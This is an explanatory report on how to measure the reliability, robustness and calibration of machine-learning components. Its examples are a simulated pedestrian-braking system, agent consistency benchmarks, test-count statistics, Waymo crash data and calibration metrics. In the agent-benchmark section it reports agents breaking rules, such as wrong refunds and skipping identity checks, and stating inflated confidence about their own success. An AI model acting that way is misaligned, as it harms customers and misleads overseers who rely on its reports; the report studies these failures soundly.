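# From Model Metrics to System Trust: Reliability, Robustness and Calibration of Machine-Learning Components

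## Models, systems and what it means to trust them

Machine learning is a way of making software in which an algorithm tunes a large set of numbers to fit examples, instead of a programmer writing out rules. The result is a model, which takes an input, such as a camera image, and returns an output, such as the label "pedestrian", often with a number for how confident the prediction is. Models are usually part of a larger system, such as a car, a hospital imaging department, a warehouse robot or, more recently, a software agent that sends email and edits files. People want to know whether the whole system works, but researchers mostly measure the model, by running it on inputs whose right answers they already know and counting how many it gets right. The resulting score is some evidence about whether the system works, but how strong that evidence is depends on much more than the score itself.

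### A detector inside a braking system

The running example is a camera-based pedestrian detector, because the design of one braking system built around such a detector is entirely public. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes that system, SMIRK, which performs emergency braking on country roads. SMIRK exists only in a driving simulator, and its developers stress that nobody should ever put it in a real vehicle, but it has the parts one would expect.

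A radar tracks objects in front of the car, and software calculates the time to collision for each. When that time drops below four seconds, a neural network processes the part of the camera image where the radar found the object and outputs whether a pedestrian is there. A separate check rejects the image if it differs too much from the training data. If the network detects a pedestrian and the image passes the check, a braking module applies the brakes at full power. The driver does everything else and can also brake at any time.

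The detector is a *component*, one part of a system. In this report, a component is usually a trained model or several models working together. The *end system* is the complete system in use: the detector, radar, check, braking module, brakes, driver, and any procedures for keeping the camera clean. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a system as a set of components bound together in order to interact, each of which is itself a system. Where to draw a system's boundary is therefore partly a choice. In this example, the boundary includes the car and its driver but not the road or the pedestrians.

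SMIRK as a whole must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The requirements for its detector concern detection performance, not collisions. Borg and colleagues ask for 93% accuracy within 80 metres, a miss rate of at most 7% within 50 metres, and false positives in no more than 0.1% of images.

A 7% miss rate per image is less alarming than it sounds, because the camera takes ten images a second and four seconds of warning gives the detector about forty. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish between errors and failures. An *error* is a wrong state inside the system that may lead to a failure, and a *failure* is the event in which the service the system delivers departs from correct service. Many errors never become failures. One missed image is an error that delays braking by perhaps a tenth of a second. But if the detector misses many images in a row, because the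 pedestrian is wearing black on an unlit road, the car may not brake at all, even though the overall miss rate can still be 7%. This is presumably why Borg and colleagues also require that, in 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, the detector misses a pedestrian in at most one.

A system can also fail when no component is at fault. SMIRK's designers assume that the car has a separate system for large animals. Suppose nobody fitted one. A moose steps out, the detector correctly outputs "no pedestrian", every part meets its specification, and the car hits the moose. Avižienis and colleagues count this as a failure too, because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for.

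Even the danger an error poses depends on parts of the system outside the detector. Borg and colleagues rated missing a pedestrian as somewhat more severe than braking hard for a traffic cone ("ghost braking"), but also as highly controllable, since the driver can still brake. They rated ghost braking as almost uncontrollable, since the driver has no chance to counteract it. Whether an error is controllable depends on the driver and cannot be determined from the detector's output.

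### Where the two ways of measuring come from

The vocabulary of errors and failures comes from dependability engineering, which developed around fault-tolerant computers. In 1980 two professional bodies in that field set up a joint committee on fundamental concepts and terminology, and the 2004 taxonomy grew out of its work. Engineers in this tradition start from the harm, asking how often and how badly the system may fail, and then allocate a share of the risk or a performance target to each component.

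Machine learning took most of its habits from benchmarks, shared collections of test inputs with known answers. The best known is ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet beat all earlier methods on it by a wide margin, and neural networks then became the dominant method in computer vision. Benchmarks made progress easy to see because separate groups could compare a single number. They also encouraged people to start from the data. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a committee of experts in the United States, points out that machine-learning projects often reuse data collected for another purpose, and that the range of environments a model can handle is then defined only by what the data happen to cover.

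The committee's leading finding is that the two communities have different methods, standards and cultures, and must reconcile them. An error rate that is excellent on ImageNet is many orders of magnitude above what safety standards allow for critical subsystems. The two fields also use some of the same words, especially "reliability", to mean different things.

### Reliability is relative to a use

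In engineering, *reliability* is the probability that something performs as required, over a stated period or number of uses, under stated conditions. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is now revising, takes nearly the same definition from an international standard. It defines reliability as the ability to "perform as required, without failure", for a given time and under given conditions. Under either definition, "this detector is 99% reliable" has no clear meaning until someone specifies the requirement, the period and the conditions.

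For the conditions, software engineers use the *operational profile*: the probability distribution of the inputs a component will meet in real use. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) refers the idea to work by Musa in 1993. Together with a record of which inputs the component gets wrong, the profile fixes the *probability of failure on demand*, which is the chance that the component fails on one input drawn from that profile. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, adapt it for models that sort inputs into classes:

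$$\lambda = \int_{\mathcal{X}} I(x)\,\mathrm{Op}(x)\,dx$$

Here $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of all possible inputs, $I(x)$ is 1 if the model misclassifies input $x$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $\mathrm{Op}(x)$ is the probability density of $x$ as the next input. The formula adds up the model's mistakes, weighting each by how often it will come up.

Some invented numbers show what the weighting does. Say a detector fails to recognise 1% of the pedestrians it meets by day and 10% of those it meets at night. In the first city, one encounter in ten happens at night. In the second, a place with long winters and late bars, it's four in ten. The failure probabilities are

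$$0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 10\% = 1.9\%$$

$$0.6 \times 1\% + 0.4 \times 10\% = 4.6\%$$

The detector is unchanged, but it fails more than twice as often in the second city. If its makers tested it on encounters split evenly between day and night, they would report a miss rate of 5.5%, which is wrong for both cities. A test score is a good estimate of the failure probability for the test set's profile, but that profile often doesn't match anyone's actual driving. Dong and colleagues call reliability a user-centred property for this reason. For example, someone who drives only after dark would experience a failure rate of 10%.

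The formula treats successive inputs as independent, but consecutive video images are not. For a braking system, a "demand" should therefore be a whole encounter with a pedestrian, as in the two cities, and converting a miss rate per image into a rate per encounter takes further reasoning. The formula also counts all misclassifications equally. Dong and colleagues note that only some of them matter for safety, and that an analysis of the whole system has to identify which ones.

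The move from one city to the other is a case of *distribution shift*, a difference between the data used to build or test a model and the data it receives in use. This shift is mild because only the proportions changed, so anyone who knows the day and night miss rates and the new share of night driving can redo the calculation. Snow would be harder to account for. If the developers never tested in snow, they have no miss rate to put into the formula, which is still correct but can't be used. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, gives a medical example of the same problem, in which a tumour classifier receives images from another hospital's scanner or images of a type of tumour that was absent from its training data.

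SMIRK's check for unfamiliar images is meant to prevent ghost braking by rejecting detections that don't resemble the training data. But it could also reject a real pedestrian who looks unusual enough, such as someone carrying a canoe, and the car might then fail to brake. Such checks are also far from dependable. According to the National Academies, existing methods have difficulty determining whether the training data cover a new input well.

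### The same word in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers often use "reliability" to mean average accuracy on a test set, or to mean that a model's confidence is believable. Sometimes the word covers several properties at once. A Stanford team whose work CSET summarises started from NIST's definition but found that it didn't specify what "perform as required" means for a model. The team settled on five measures: accuracy on data like the training data, accuracy on data that differ somewhat, the ability to flag data that differ a lot, the quality of confidence estimates, and resistance to inputs that an adversary has altered.

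The team then found that the five mostly don't move together, across more than 500 models and three image-recognition tasks (animal species, cancer in medical images, land use from satellites). Almost every change to the training improved one measure and barely changed the others. The main exception was starting from a model that had already learned from a broad collection of data, which improved the measures much more widely but slightly reduced accuracy on familiar data. None of the three tasks involved driving, and the team scored all the models in isolation. Still, if one measure can improve this easily without the others, using one word for all five is likely to cause confusion. From here on, this report uses "reliability" only in the engineering sense and calls the other properties by their own names.

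*Robustness* is how well performance holds when inputs or conditions depart from the nominal ones the designers had in mind. Machine-learning papers often use a narrower definition, in which the model's answer should stay the same under any small change to the input. A model can be perfectly robust in this narrow sense and still be useless. Dong and colleagues give the example of a classifier that outputs "dog" for every picture. Similarly, a braking system that classified every object on its radar as a pedestrian would never miss a pedestrian, but it would also brake for every traffic cone.

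A detector can also be reliable without being robust. For example, fog might blind a detector used in a shuttle that runs along a single fenced road. If the shuttle runs only in clear weather, the detector's failure rate in use can still be very low. Restricting use like this is a respectable way to make a system safe, provided the operator keeps enforcing the restriction.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency. When a calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, 80% of them are right. A well-calibrated model isn't necessarily a good one, although people often take the term to mean that. Suppose one in five of the objects that the radar flags is a pedestrian. A detector that outputs "20% pedestrian" for each is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish pedestrians from other objects.

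The opposite combination causes a subtler problem. A detector might distinguish pedestrians from everything else almost without error, yet assign them a confidence of only about 60%. It would score very well on accuracy, but if it were connected to a braking module that acts only above 90% confidence, the car would never brake. The accuracy figure would be correct and the module would work as designed, but that design would rest on a wrong assumption about the detector's confidence scores.

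### Trust and trustworthiness

Avižienis and colleagues define trust as accepted dependence. The acceptance can be explicit, as in a contract, unthinking, or unwilling when there is no alternative. They gauge trust by how little one party guards against another's failures. By that measure, a driver who looks at a phone while the car monitors the road trusts the car a great deal, even if he would say otherwise in a survey.

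*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes how much people trust a system from how much they ought to, and warns that a mismatch can have serious consequences. In what follows, *trustworthiness* means the degree to which evidence justifies relying on a system for a stated use. NIST uses the word more broadly to include privacy, fairness, accountability and other properties, though it too treats validity and reliability as the base. Under the narrower definition, a car that would in fact never hit anybody is not yet trustworthy if nobody has good grounds for believing that.

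Drivers' trust also affects how well the whole system performs. Borg and colleagues could treat a missed pedestrian as controllable because a driver was there to brake. If SMIRK were in real cars and worked well for a year, some drivers would probably stop watching so closely. More of the detector's misses would then end in a collision, even though its miss rate had not changed.

Suppose a supplier delivers a detector with excellent scores for accuracy, calibration and robustness. To say how often the car will fail to brake for someone, the carmaker would also need to know the operational profile and roughly how closely the test data resembled it. It would need to know whether misses are scattered or come in runs, what the braking module does with an uncertain output, whether weather that impairs the camera also degrades the radar, and how the driver behaves. It would also need to know how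 many encounters have been tested, since a detector with no failures in a hundred trials has the same score as one with none in a million.

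## Measuring how often a model fails, and how much testing a claim needs

A test score is usually an average over many inputs, and two models with the same average can behave very differently in use. This is easiest to see with AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in several steps by calling other software. An agent may complete a task once and fail when given the same task again, whereas a trained image classifier normally gives the same image the same label every time.

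### Two agents that both score 80%

Suppose agent A always solves the same 80% of the tasks in a test and never solves the rest. Agent B solves each task with probability 0.8, independently on every attempt. If both agents take the test once, both will score about 80%.

If we pick a task at random and run it five times, agent A has a 0.80 chance of succeeding every time, because it always succeeds on the 80% of tasks it can do. Agent B's chance is $0.8^5$, or about 0.33. If the agents handle refunds, five customers with the same request are much more likely to all get the same correct treatment from A. A's owner can also work out which tasks it fails and send those to a person, which B's owner can't do because B's failures aren't confined to particular tasks. B is the better choice when somebody can check the answers easily, because at least one of its five attempts will almost certainly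 be right, whereas repeating a task that A can't do adds expense without producing a right answer.

Two measures separate the agents. Write $p_t$ for the probability that an agent solves task $t$, and $T$ for the number of tasks:

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-p_t)^k\right] \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t^{\,k}$$

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. With $k=5$, agent A gets 0.80 on both, while B gets 0.9997 and 0.33. Pass@k suits a programmer who can check each attempt and keep one that works, while pass^k suits a service in which every attempt has consequences. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), which tests three language models on customer-service tasks, reports both measures at $k=4$.

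A third measure, outcome consistency, comes from Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*:

$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2p_t-1)^2$$

A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at it, and 0 if the agent succeeds half the time. Agent A scores 1 and agent B scores 0.36. An agent that fails at everything also scores 1, so the score means little without the agent's accuracy.

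In practice $p_t$ is unknown, so Rabanser and colleagues estimate it from five runs. This makes agents look more consistent than they are, because an erratic agent will sometimes succeed five times in a row by luck. Agent B would score about 0.49 on average with five runs. Comparisons between agents are still reasonably reliable, since every agent gets five runs, but the absolute values are a bit too high.

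### Fifteen models, twelve metrics

Outcome consistency is one of twelve metrics that Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton put together after surveying how aviation, nuclear power, carmaking and other safety-critical industries judge their systems. They group the metrics into four dimensions.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task end the same way |
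| | Action mix | Whether runs use the same kinds of action equally often |
| | Action order | Whether runs take their actions in the same sequence |
| | Resources | How much cost, time and number of calls vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools time out or return errors, relative to normal accuracy |
| | Environment | Accuracy after changes to data formats and field names, relative to normal |
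| | Prompt | Accuracy on reworded instructions, relative to normal |
| Predictability | Calibration | How closely stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | How often a success has higher confidence than a failure |
| | Brier score | The squared gap between confidence and outcome |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm severity | How bad the violations are when they happen |

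They applied these to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline. It talks to a simulated customer, looks things up and changes bookings, and succeeds if the database ends up in the right state.

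Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in a model's output where the model allowed it, so the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences that depend on how busy a server is. They had another model reword each task five times, with typos and abbreviations, and they injected faults into tool calls with a probability of 20%. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

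Accuracy rose steadily over the two years. The combined score, which Rabanser and colleagues call reliability, rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Calibration and compliance improved most clearly. Early models were badly overconfident, while in recent ones, especially Anthropic's Claude models, confidence tracks the success rate more closely. On τ-bench, however, every agent remained severely overconfident, and only the newer Claude models did modestly better. The newest models broke far fewer rules, though charging or refunding the wrong amount was still the most common violation.

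Outcome consistency was low in all models, including the newest. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of solving a task and so can vary more between runs. On GAIA, some models became more consistent as the questions got harder, probably because they failed the hard ones every time.

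Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it worsened for some of the most recent models. Even on τ-bench, dropping the tasks the agent was least confident about raised most models' accuracy no more than dropping tasks at random.

Most agents coped well with broken tools and changed formats, though the researchers tested only a narrow range of each. Rewording the questions caused more trouble, even though one would expect a typo to be easier to handle than a server error. Several models lost a lot of accuracy on GAIA, but most frontier models lost little on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's airline tasks allow only a few valid sequences of actions, so a slight misreading does limited damage, whereas on the open web it can send the agent on a completely different search.

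The combined score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, and leaves out safety. If safety were averaged in, an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would lose very little, so the researchers want people to treat safety as a separate, hard constraint. That seems right, but their safety score has a milder form of the same weakness. It equals one minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity, with a weight of 1 for the gravest violations and 0.25 for minor ones. An agent that commits a grave violation in 1% of tasks therefore gets 0.99, and so does an agent that commits a minor one in 4%. A buyer would need to see the violation rate and the average severity separately.

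Rabanser and colleagues argue that even capable models need these measurements, because capability guarantees consistency only at perfect accuracy, where an agent can also be fully confident about everything. Below that, agents can still differ considerably, as agents A and B show.

The researchers acknowledge that their study covers only two benchmarks, with one set of surrounding software for each, and that a language model judged the safety violations. They also note that the choice of metrics and weights is partly subjective, and that the agents might have been even less consistent with the usual randomness switched on. They say they are not measuring reliability in the engineering sense, because nobody has yet settled what counts as a failure for an agent, or what demands it will face and under what conditions. A high score therefore can't be converted into the probability that an agent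 will fail in a real workplace.

### When the answer key is wrong

The τ-bench results come from only 26 tasks. Rabanser and colleagues dropped 24 of the original 50 airline tasks because *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) had found errors in them. Some had a wrong answer key and some had ambiguous instructions. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the cleaned set also lists tasks that no agent could complete because they refer to past dates.

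If all 24 tasks rejected correct work, a perfect agent would score 52%. The actual effect was presumably smaller, since an agent can still pass an ambiguous task, but accuracy rose significantly for all agents once the researchers removed the bad tasks.

Calibration improved a great deal too. An agent that solves a task correctly and states 95% confidence is counted as overconfident if the answer key is wrong, so part of the agents' apparent miscalibration came from errors in the test. Consistency did not reliably improve, which makes sense, because an agent that gives the same correct answer five times and is marked wrong each time is still perfectly consistent. More runs would therefore not have exposed the errors, and someone had to read the tasks to find them.

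### The rule of three

Twenty-six tasks are also very few. If an agent passes every one of them, how high could its true failure rate still be?

Let $\lambda$ be the probability of failure on one demand, and suppose a tester tries $n$ independent demands. The chance that all of them go well is $(1-\lambda)^n$. The larger $\lambda$ is, the less likely a clean record becomes. The usual upper bound is the value of $\lambda$ at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

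$$(1-\lambda)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05 = 2.996$. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and it is close once $n$ passes a few dozen. For 26 tasks with no failures, the exact bound is 11%. The bound is about 3% for the pedestrian detector with no failures in a hundred trials, and three in a million for the one with no failures in a million.

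The 95% means that a system whose failure rate is above the bound would fail at least once in at least 95% of tests of that size. That doesn't imply a 95% probability that this particular system's rate is below the bound, although people often read it that way.

The rule also gives the number of trials a claim needs. Supporting a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and supporting 1 in a billion takes about 3 billion. A single failure raises the 3 in the rule to about 4.7. A tester who sees one failure in 3,000 trials can therefore claim only a rate of 1.6 in 1,000, and would need roughly 4,700 trials in total, with no second failure, to support the original claim.

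### What the rule takes for granted

The derivation assumes that trials are independent, drawn from the operational profile, run on a model that doesn't change, and graded correctly. Real tests fall short on each of these assumptions, sometimes on all four at once.

Repeated trials are often not independent. Running 26 tasks five times each produces 130 results, but for agent A the last 104 add no information. Events in field data also cluster. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) analysed 479 occasions between late 2017 and late 2019 on which self-driving test cars in California left autonomous mode. If such events were independent, their dispersion around the trend would be about 1. It was close to 1 for Cruise and Zoox, about 2 for Waymo and about 3 for Pony AI. Waymo's cars appeared to be improving slightly when the events were assumed to be independent,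 but the improvement was indistinguishable from noise once the analysis allowed for the extra dispersion. With a dispersion of 3, 3,000 trials provide roughly as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

Trials also have to match the proportions of conditions in real use. Sampling tests from the operational profile is established practice for conventional software, but when Dong and colleagues reviewed the field for machine-learning components, they knew of only two recent papers that did it. Much of the other testing work tries to find as many failures as possible. That helps developers fix them, but a count of failures from a deliberate search for hard cases does not estimate how often failures occur in use. Testers can oversample rare conditions if they then reweight the results, as with the two cities' day and night driving. Nobody has a profile to sample from for a general-purpose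 agent, which may meet any web page or instruction.

When developers retrain a model, reword its instructions or connect it to new tools, the trials on the old version become evidence about something that is no longer in use. Pan and colleagues recommend documenting every such change and retesting whatever it affects. Developers commonly cheat, often without meaning to, by repairing a failure and then counting the earlier successes but not the failure.

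Grading errors can make a model look worse or better than it is. If one answer key in a hundred is wrong, a perfect model will seem to fail about 1% of the time however long the test runs. If graders overlook half of the real failures, 3,000 trials with no recorded failures support a claim no stronger than 2 failures in 1,000. Failures are easy to overlook with agents because an agent can reach the right result by the wrong procedure. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check, and it still passes by τ-bench's own criterion. *Beyond Task Completion* adds measures of how the agent behaved along the way and uses GPT-5 to score those that require judgement. GPT-5 was also one of the three agents under test, so as a judge it may miss the same kinds of mistakes it makes as an agent.

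Outside the laboratory, often nobody counts the trials. Pan and colleagues point out that most reports of AI incidents don't record how much people used the system, so they can't be used to calculate an incident rate. In the Californian data, ranking the companies by total events produces a different order from ranking them by events per mile.

### Failure rates too low to test

Even when all its assumptions hold, the rule of three is impractical at the failure rates some industries demand. Aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Showing this with the rule of three would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340 years of continuous flight by a thousand aircraft.

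Two papers from 1993 made this argument about ordinary software. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that statistical testing could not establish such rates in any practical amount of time. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, put the difficulty in a form that is easy to remember. Suppose an observer starts with no idea of a system's failure rate and treats all values as equally likely. After $t$ hours without a failure, the probability that it survives a further $s$ hours is

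$$\frac{t}{t+s}$$

After a year without a failure, then, the chance of another such year is one half. To be 99.9% sure of one more failure-free hour, the observer must already have seen 999 failure-free hours. The observer can be confident about a future period roughly as long as the record, but not one several orders of magnitude longer. Littlewood and Strigini also considered other kinds of evidence, such as a good development process or experience with similar products, and doubted that any of it could close so large a gap.

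Kalra and Paddock applied the same arithmetic to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation study. In the United States, about 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet does no worse, it would have to drive 275 million miles without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If the fleet's death rate is about the same as the human rate, estimating it to within 20% would require observing around 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles.

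### Adding what is already known

All of these calculations assume no prior knowledge of the system, but engineers have results from simulation, components and earlier versions. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with test results, though the answer may then depend heavily on a largely arbitrary prior distribution.

Conservative Bayesian inference, which Littlewood, Strigini and colleagues later developed, reduces that problem by asking for less. The assessor doesn't supply a whole distribution, only a statement such as "before testing, I am 90% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000". The method then considers every prior distribution compatible with that statement and uses the one that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion. Write $\theta$ for the prior confidence that $\lambda$ is at most $\varepsilon$, and let $p$ be the higher rate that the assessor wants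 to claim. The worst prior puts probability $\theta$ exactly at $\varepsilon$ and everything else just above $p$. After $n$ clean trials, Bayes' rule gives

$$\Pr(\lambda \le p) \;\ge\; \frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

Take $p$ as 1 in 1,000 and $\varepsilon$ as 1 in 10,000. An assessor with 90% prior confidence reaches 95% after about 830 clean trials instead of 3,000. With 80% it takes about 1,730. With 50% it takes about 3,270, which is more than the rule of three asks for. (The two kinds of 95% are not quite the same thing, since one is a degree of belief and the other describes a testing procedure, but the comparison shows the size of the effort.)

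Prior evidence therefore helps, mainly when there is already a lot of it, but it doesn't make the most extreme claims practical to test. An assessor who wants to claim a failure rate of 1 in a billion, and is already 90% confident that the rate is ten times lower, still has to run 830 million trials. Conventional software allows another argument, because a short program may contain no faults at all. An assessor who is 90% sure of that can be at least 90% sure that the program will never fail, however long people use it. This argument doesn't work for a pedestrian detector that is allowed to miss up to 7% of images.

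Justifying the 90% is the hard part. Dong and colleagues say that their earlier Bayesian work on self-driving cars provided a way to add knowledge about components to road data but did not discuss where to get that knowledge. Their later work tries to get it from the operational profile and from tests of how the model responds to small input changes. How much to rely on the result depends on those tests.

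### 271 million driverless miles

Ten years after Kalra and Paddock's study, one fleet has nearly reached their number. Waymo reports that its taxis drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas.

Waymo's cars were in 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with about 93 expected for human drivers over the same distance. Crashes with a serious injury or a death were 95% below the human benchmark, at about 3 instead of 58. Even with so few crashes, the upper end of a 95% interval is just under 9, far below 58, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The reduction in crashes that injured pedestrians has also held up as the mileage grew, from 92% in an earlier Waymo comparison at 56.7 million miles to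 93% now.

The comparison has weaknesses, most of which Waymo itself describes. The figures for human drivers come from police reports, which miss many crashes. Waymo corrects for this in the overall injury figures but not in the serious-injury figures, where missing reports would make human drivers look safer than they are. It adjusts for where in a city its cars drive but not for the time of day. The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it reflects actual driving rather than careful driving. Waymo also chose the methods, although it has published them in peer-reviewed journals and released the data for others to check.

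The headline figure, 82% fewer crashes with any injury, is another average that covers a wide range. The reduction is 96% for crashes at intersections but 48% for rear-end collisions. It is 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles, mostly because the human crash rate is much higher in San Francisco, while Waymo's rates in the two cities are fairly similar.

Waymo's 271 million miles are still too few to support a claim about deaths, as the company acknowledges. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles assumed a record with no deaths. At the national rate they used, human drivers would cause about three deaths over Waymo's distance, so even a record with none would be only borderline statistically significant. Waymo counts fatal crashes together with serious injuries and gives no separate figure for deaths.

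The miles also come from many versions of the software, which Waymo pools because splitting them up would leave too little data for each. When Waymo had driven about 170 million miles in total, it was covering over 4 million a week. At that pace, a single version would need well over a year to accumulate 275 million miles. Applying the pooled record to a new version requires an argument that the new version is at least as good as the old ones, and that argument can't be made from mileage alone. Waymo relies on a separate safety assessment before each release.

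The record also doesn't cover conditions that the cars have rarely met. The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little, and none of the five areas gets much snow. Within these limits, the record is much better evidence than any benchmark score, because it counts crashes under the real operational profile and covers the complete system, including the remote staff a car can ask for help. Because it measures the whole system, it is very weak evidence about any one component. A rate of seven crashes with injured pedestrians in 271 million miles is consistent with a superb detector, or with a mediocre one in a car that has several other ways of detecting people.

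## Measuring whether a model's confidence can be believed

A failure rate describes a model's outputs as a group. Many systems also have to decide how to act on each output, for example by braking for one object but not the next, or by sending only the doubtful scans to a radiologist. They base these decisions on the confidence the model attaches to each output, which is useful only if somebody has checked how often outputs with a given confidence are correct.

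Calibration, the agreement between confidence and observed frequency, has a formal definition in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* by Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017). Write $\hat{Y}$ for the model's answer, $\hat{P}$ for its confidence and $Y$ for the right answer. The model is perfectly calibrated if

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=Y \mid \hat{P}=p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

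No finite test can check this directly, because confidence varies continuously and few answers share exactly the same value. Testers therefore sort the answers into bins, such as all those with confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

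$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose model 1 gives 600 answers at 95% confidence, of which 540 are right, and 400 answers at 70% confidence, of which 300 are right. Its confidence is five points too high in the first group and five points too low in the second, so its ECE is 0.05. Model 2 gives every answer a confidence of 84% and is right 84% of the time, so its ECE is 0. Both models get 840 answers right out of 1,000.

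Model 2 has the better ECE, but its confidence doesn't help find its mistakes. A clinic using model 1 could have a doctor check the 400 less confident answers, which contain 100 of the 160 errors. The doctor would have to check about 625 of model 2's answers, picked at random, to catch as many errors.

The *Brier score* does register this difference. It is the mean squared gap between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Model 1 scores 0.1315 and model 2 scores 0.1344, and lower is better. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the score splits into three parts. If $c_g$ is the confidence in group $g$, $a_g$ the accuracy in that group and $\bar{a}$ the overall accuracy, then

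$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}(c_g-a_g)^2}_{\text{calibration}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}(a_g-\bar{a})^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar{a}(1-\bar{a})}_{\text{outcome uncertainty}}$$

This gives $0.0025 - 0.0054 + 0.1344$ for model 1. The first two terms are zero for model 2. Poor calibration worsens model 1's score slightly, but resolution, which measures how far the accuracy of its groups differs from the average, improves it by more. Correcting its confidence levels to 90% and 75% would improve its score to 0.129.

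The Brier score is also a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. If an answer has a probability $q$ of being right and the model states $p$, the expected penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

which is smallest when $p=q$. Squaring matters here. With the plain difference between confidence and outcome, a forecaster who believed 70% would do best by claiming 100%. ECE isn't proper either, since any model can get close to zero by attaching its average accuracy to every answer, as model 2 does.

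Another proper scoring rule is *log loss*, the average of $-\ln p$ for right answers and $-\ln(1-p)$ for wrong ones. It penalises confident errors much more heavily, and a single wrong answer given with 100% confidence makes the whole average infinite.

Discrimination needs a separate measure, usually the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every confidence would leave it unchanged.

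| Score | Model 1 | Model 2 | Better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.05 | 0 | Lower |
| Brier score | 0.1315 | 0.1344 | Lower |
| Log loss | 0.435 | 0.440 | Lower |
| AUROC | 0.63 | 0.50 | Higher |

### What a low calibration error can hide

ECE depends on the choice of bins. If a tester put all of model 1's answers into one bin from 0.5 to 1, the average confidence would be 85% and the accuracy 84%. The ECE would fall from 0.05 to 0.01 because the model's overconfidence in one group would cancel its underconfidence in the other.

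Narrower bins cause the opposite problem, because each one holds fewer answers. If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers at 80% confidence, six or nine of them might be right by luck. The average gap between confidence and accuracy from luck alone is nearly 10 percentage points for ten answers and about 1 point for 1,000. ECE adds up absolute gaps, so they don't cancel, and small tests make good models look miscalibrated. Two ECE values are comparable only if they come from similar numbers of answers and the same bins.

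The definition above also covers only the model's top answer. Suppose a detector outputs 60% pedestrian, 30% cyclist and 10% nothing. Among images with this output, 60% show a pedestrian, 10% show a cyclist and 30% show nothing. The top answer is perfectly calibrated, but a braking module that adds the pedestrian and cyclist probabilities would put the chance of a person being present at 90%, when it is 70%. Full calibration requires every probability in the output to match its frequency. Researchers mostly test the weaker condition because it is more practical. With a thousand classes, hardly any two outputs are alike, so it is hard to measure how often each class occurs for a given output.

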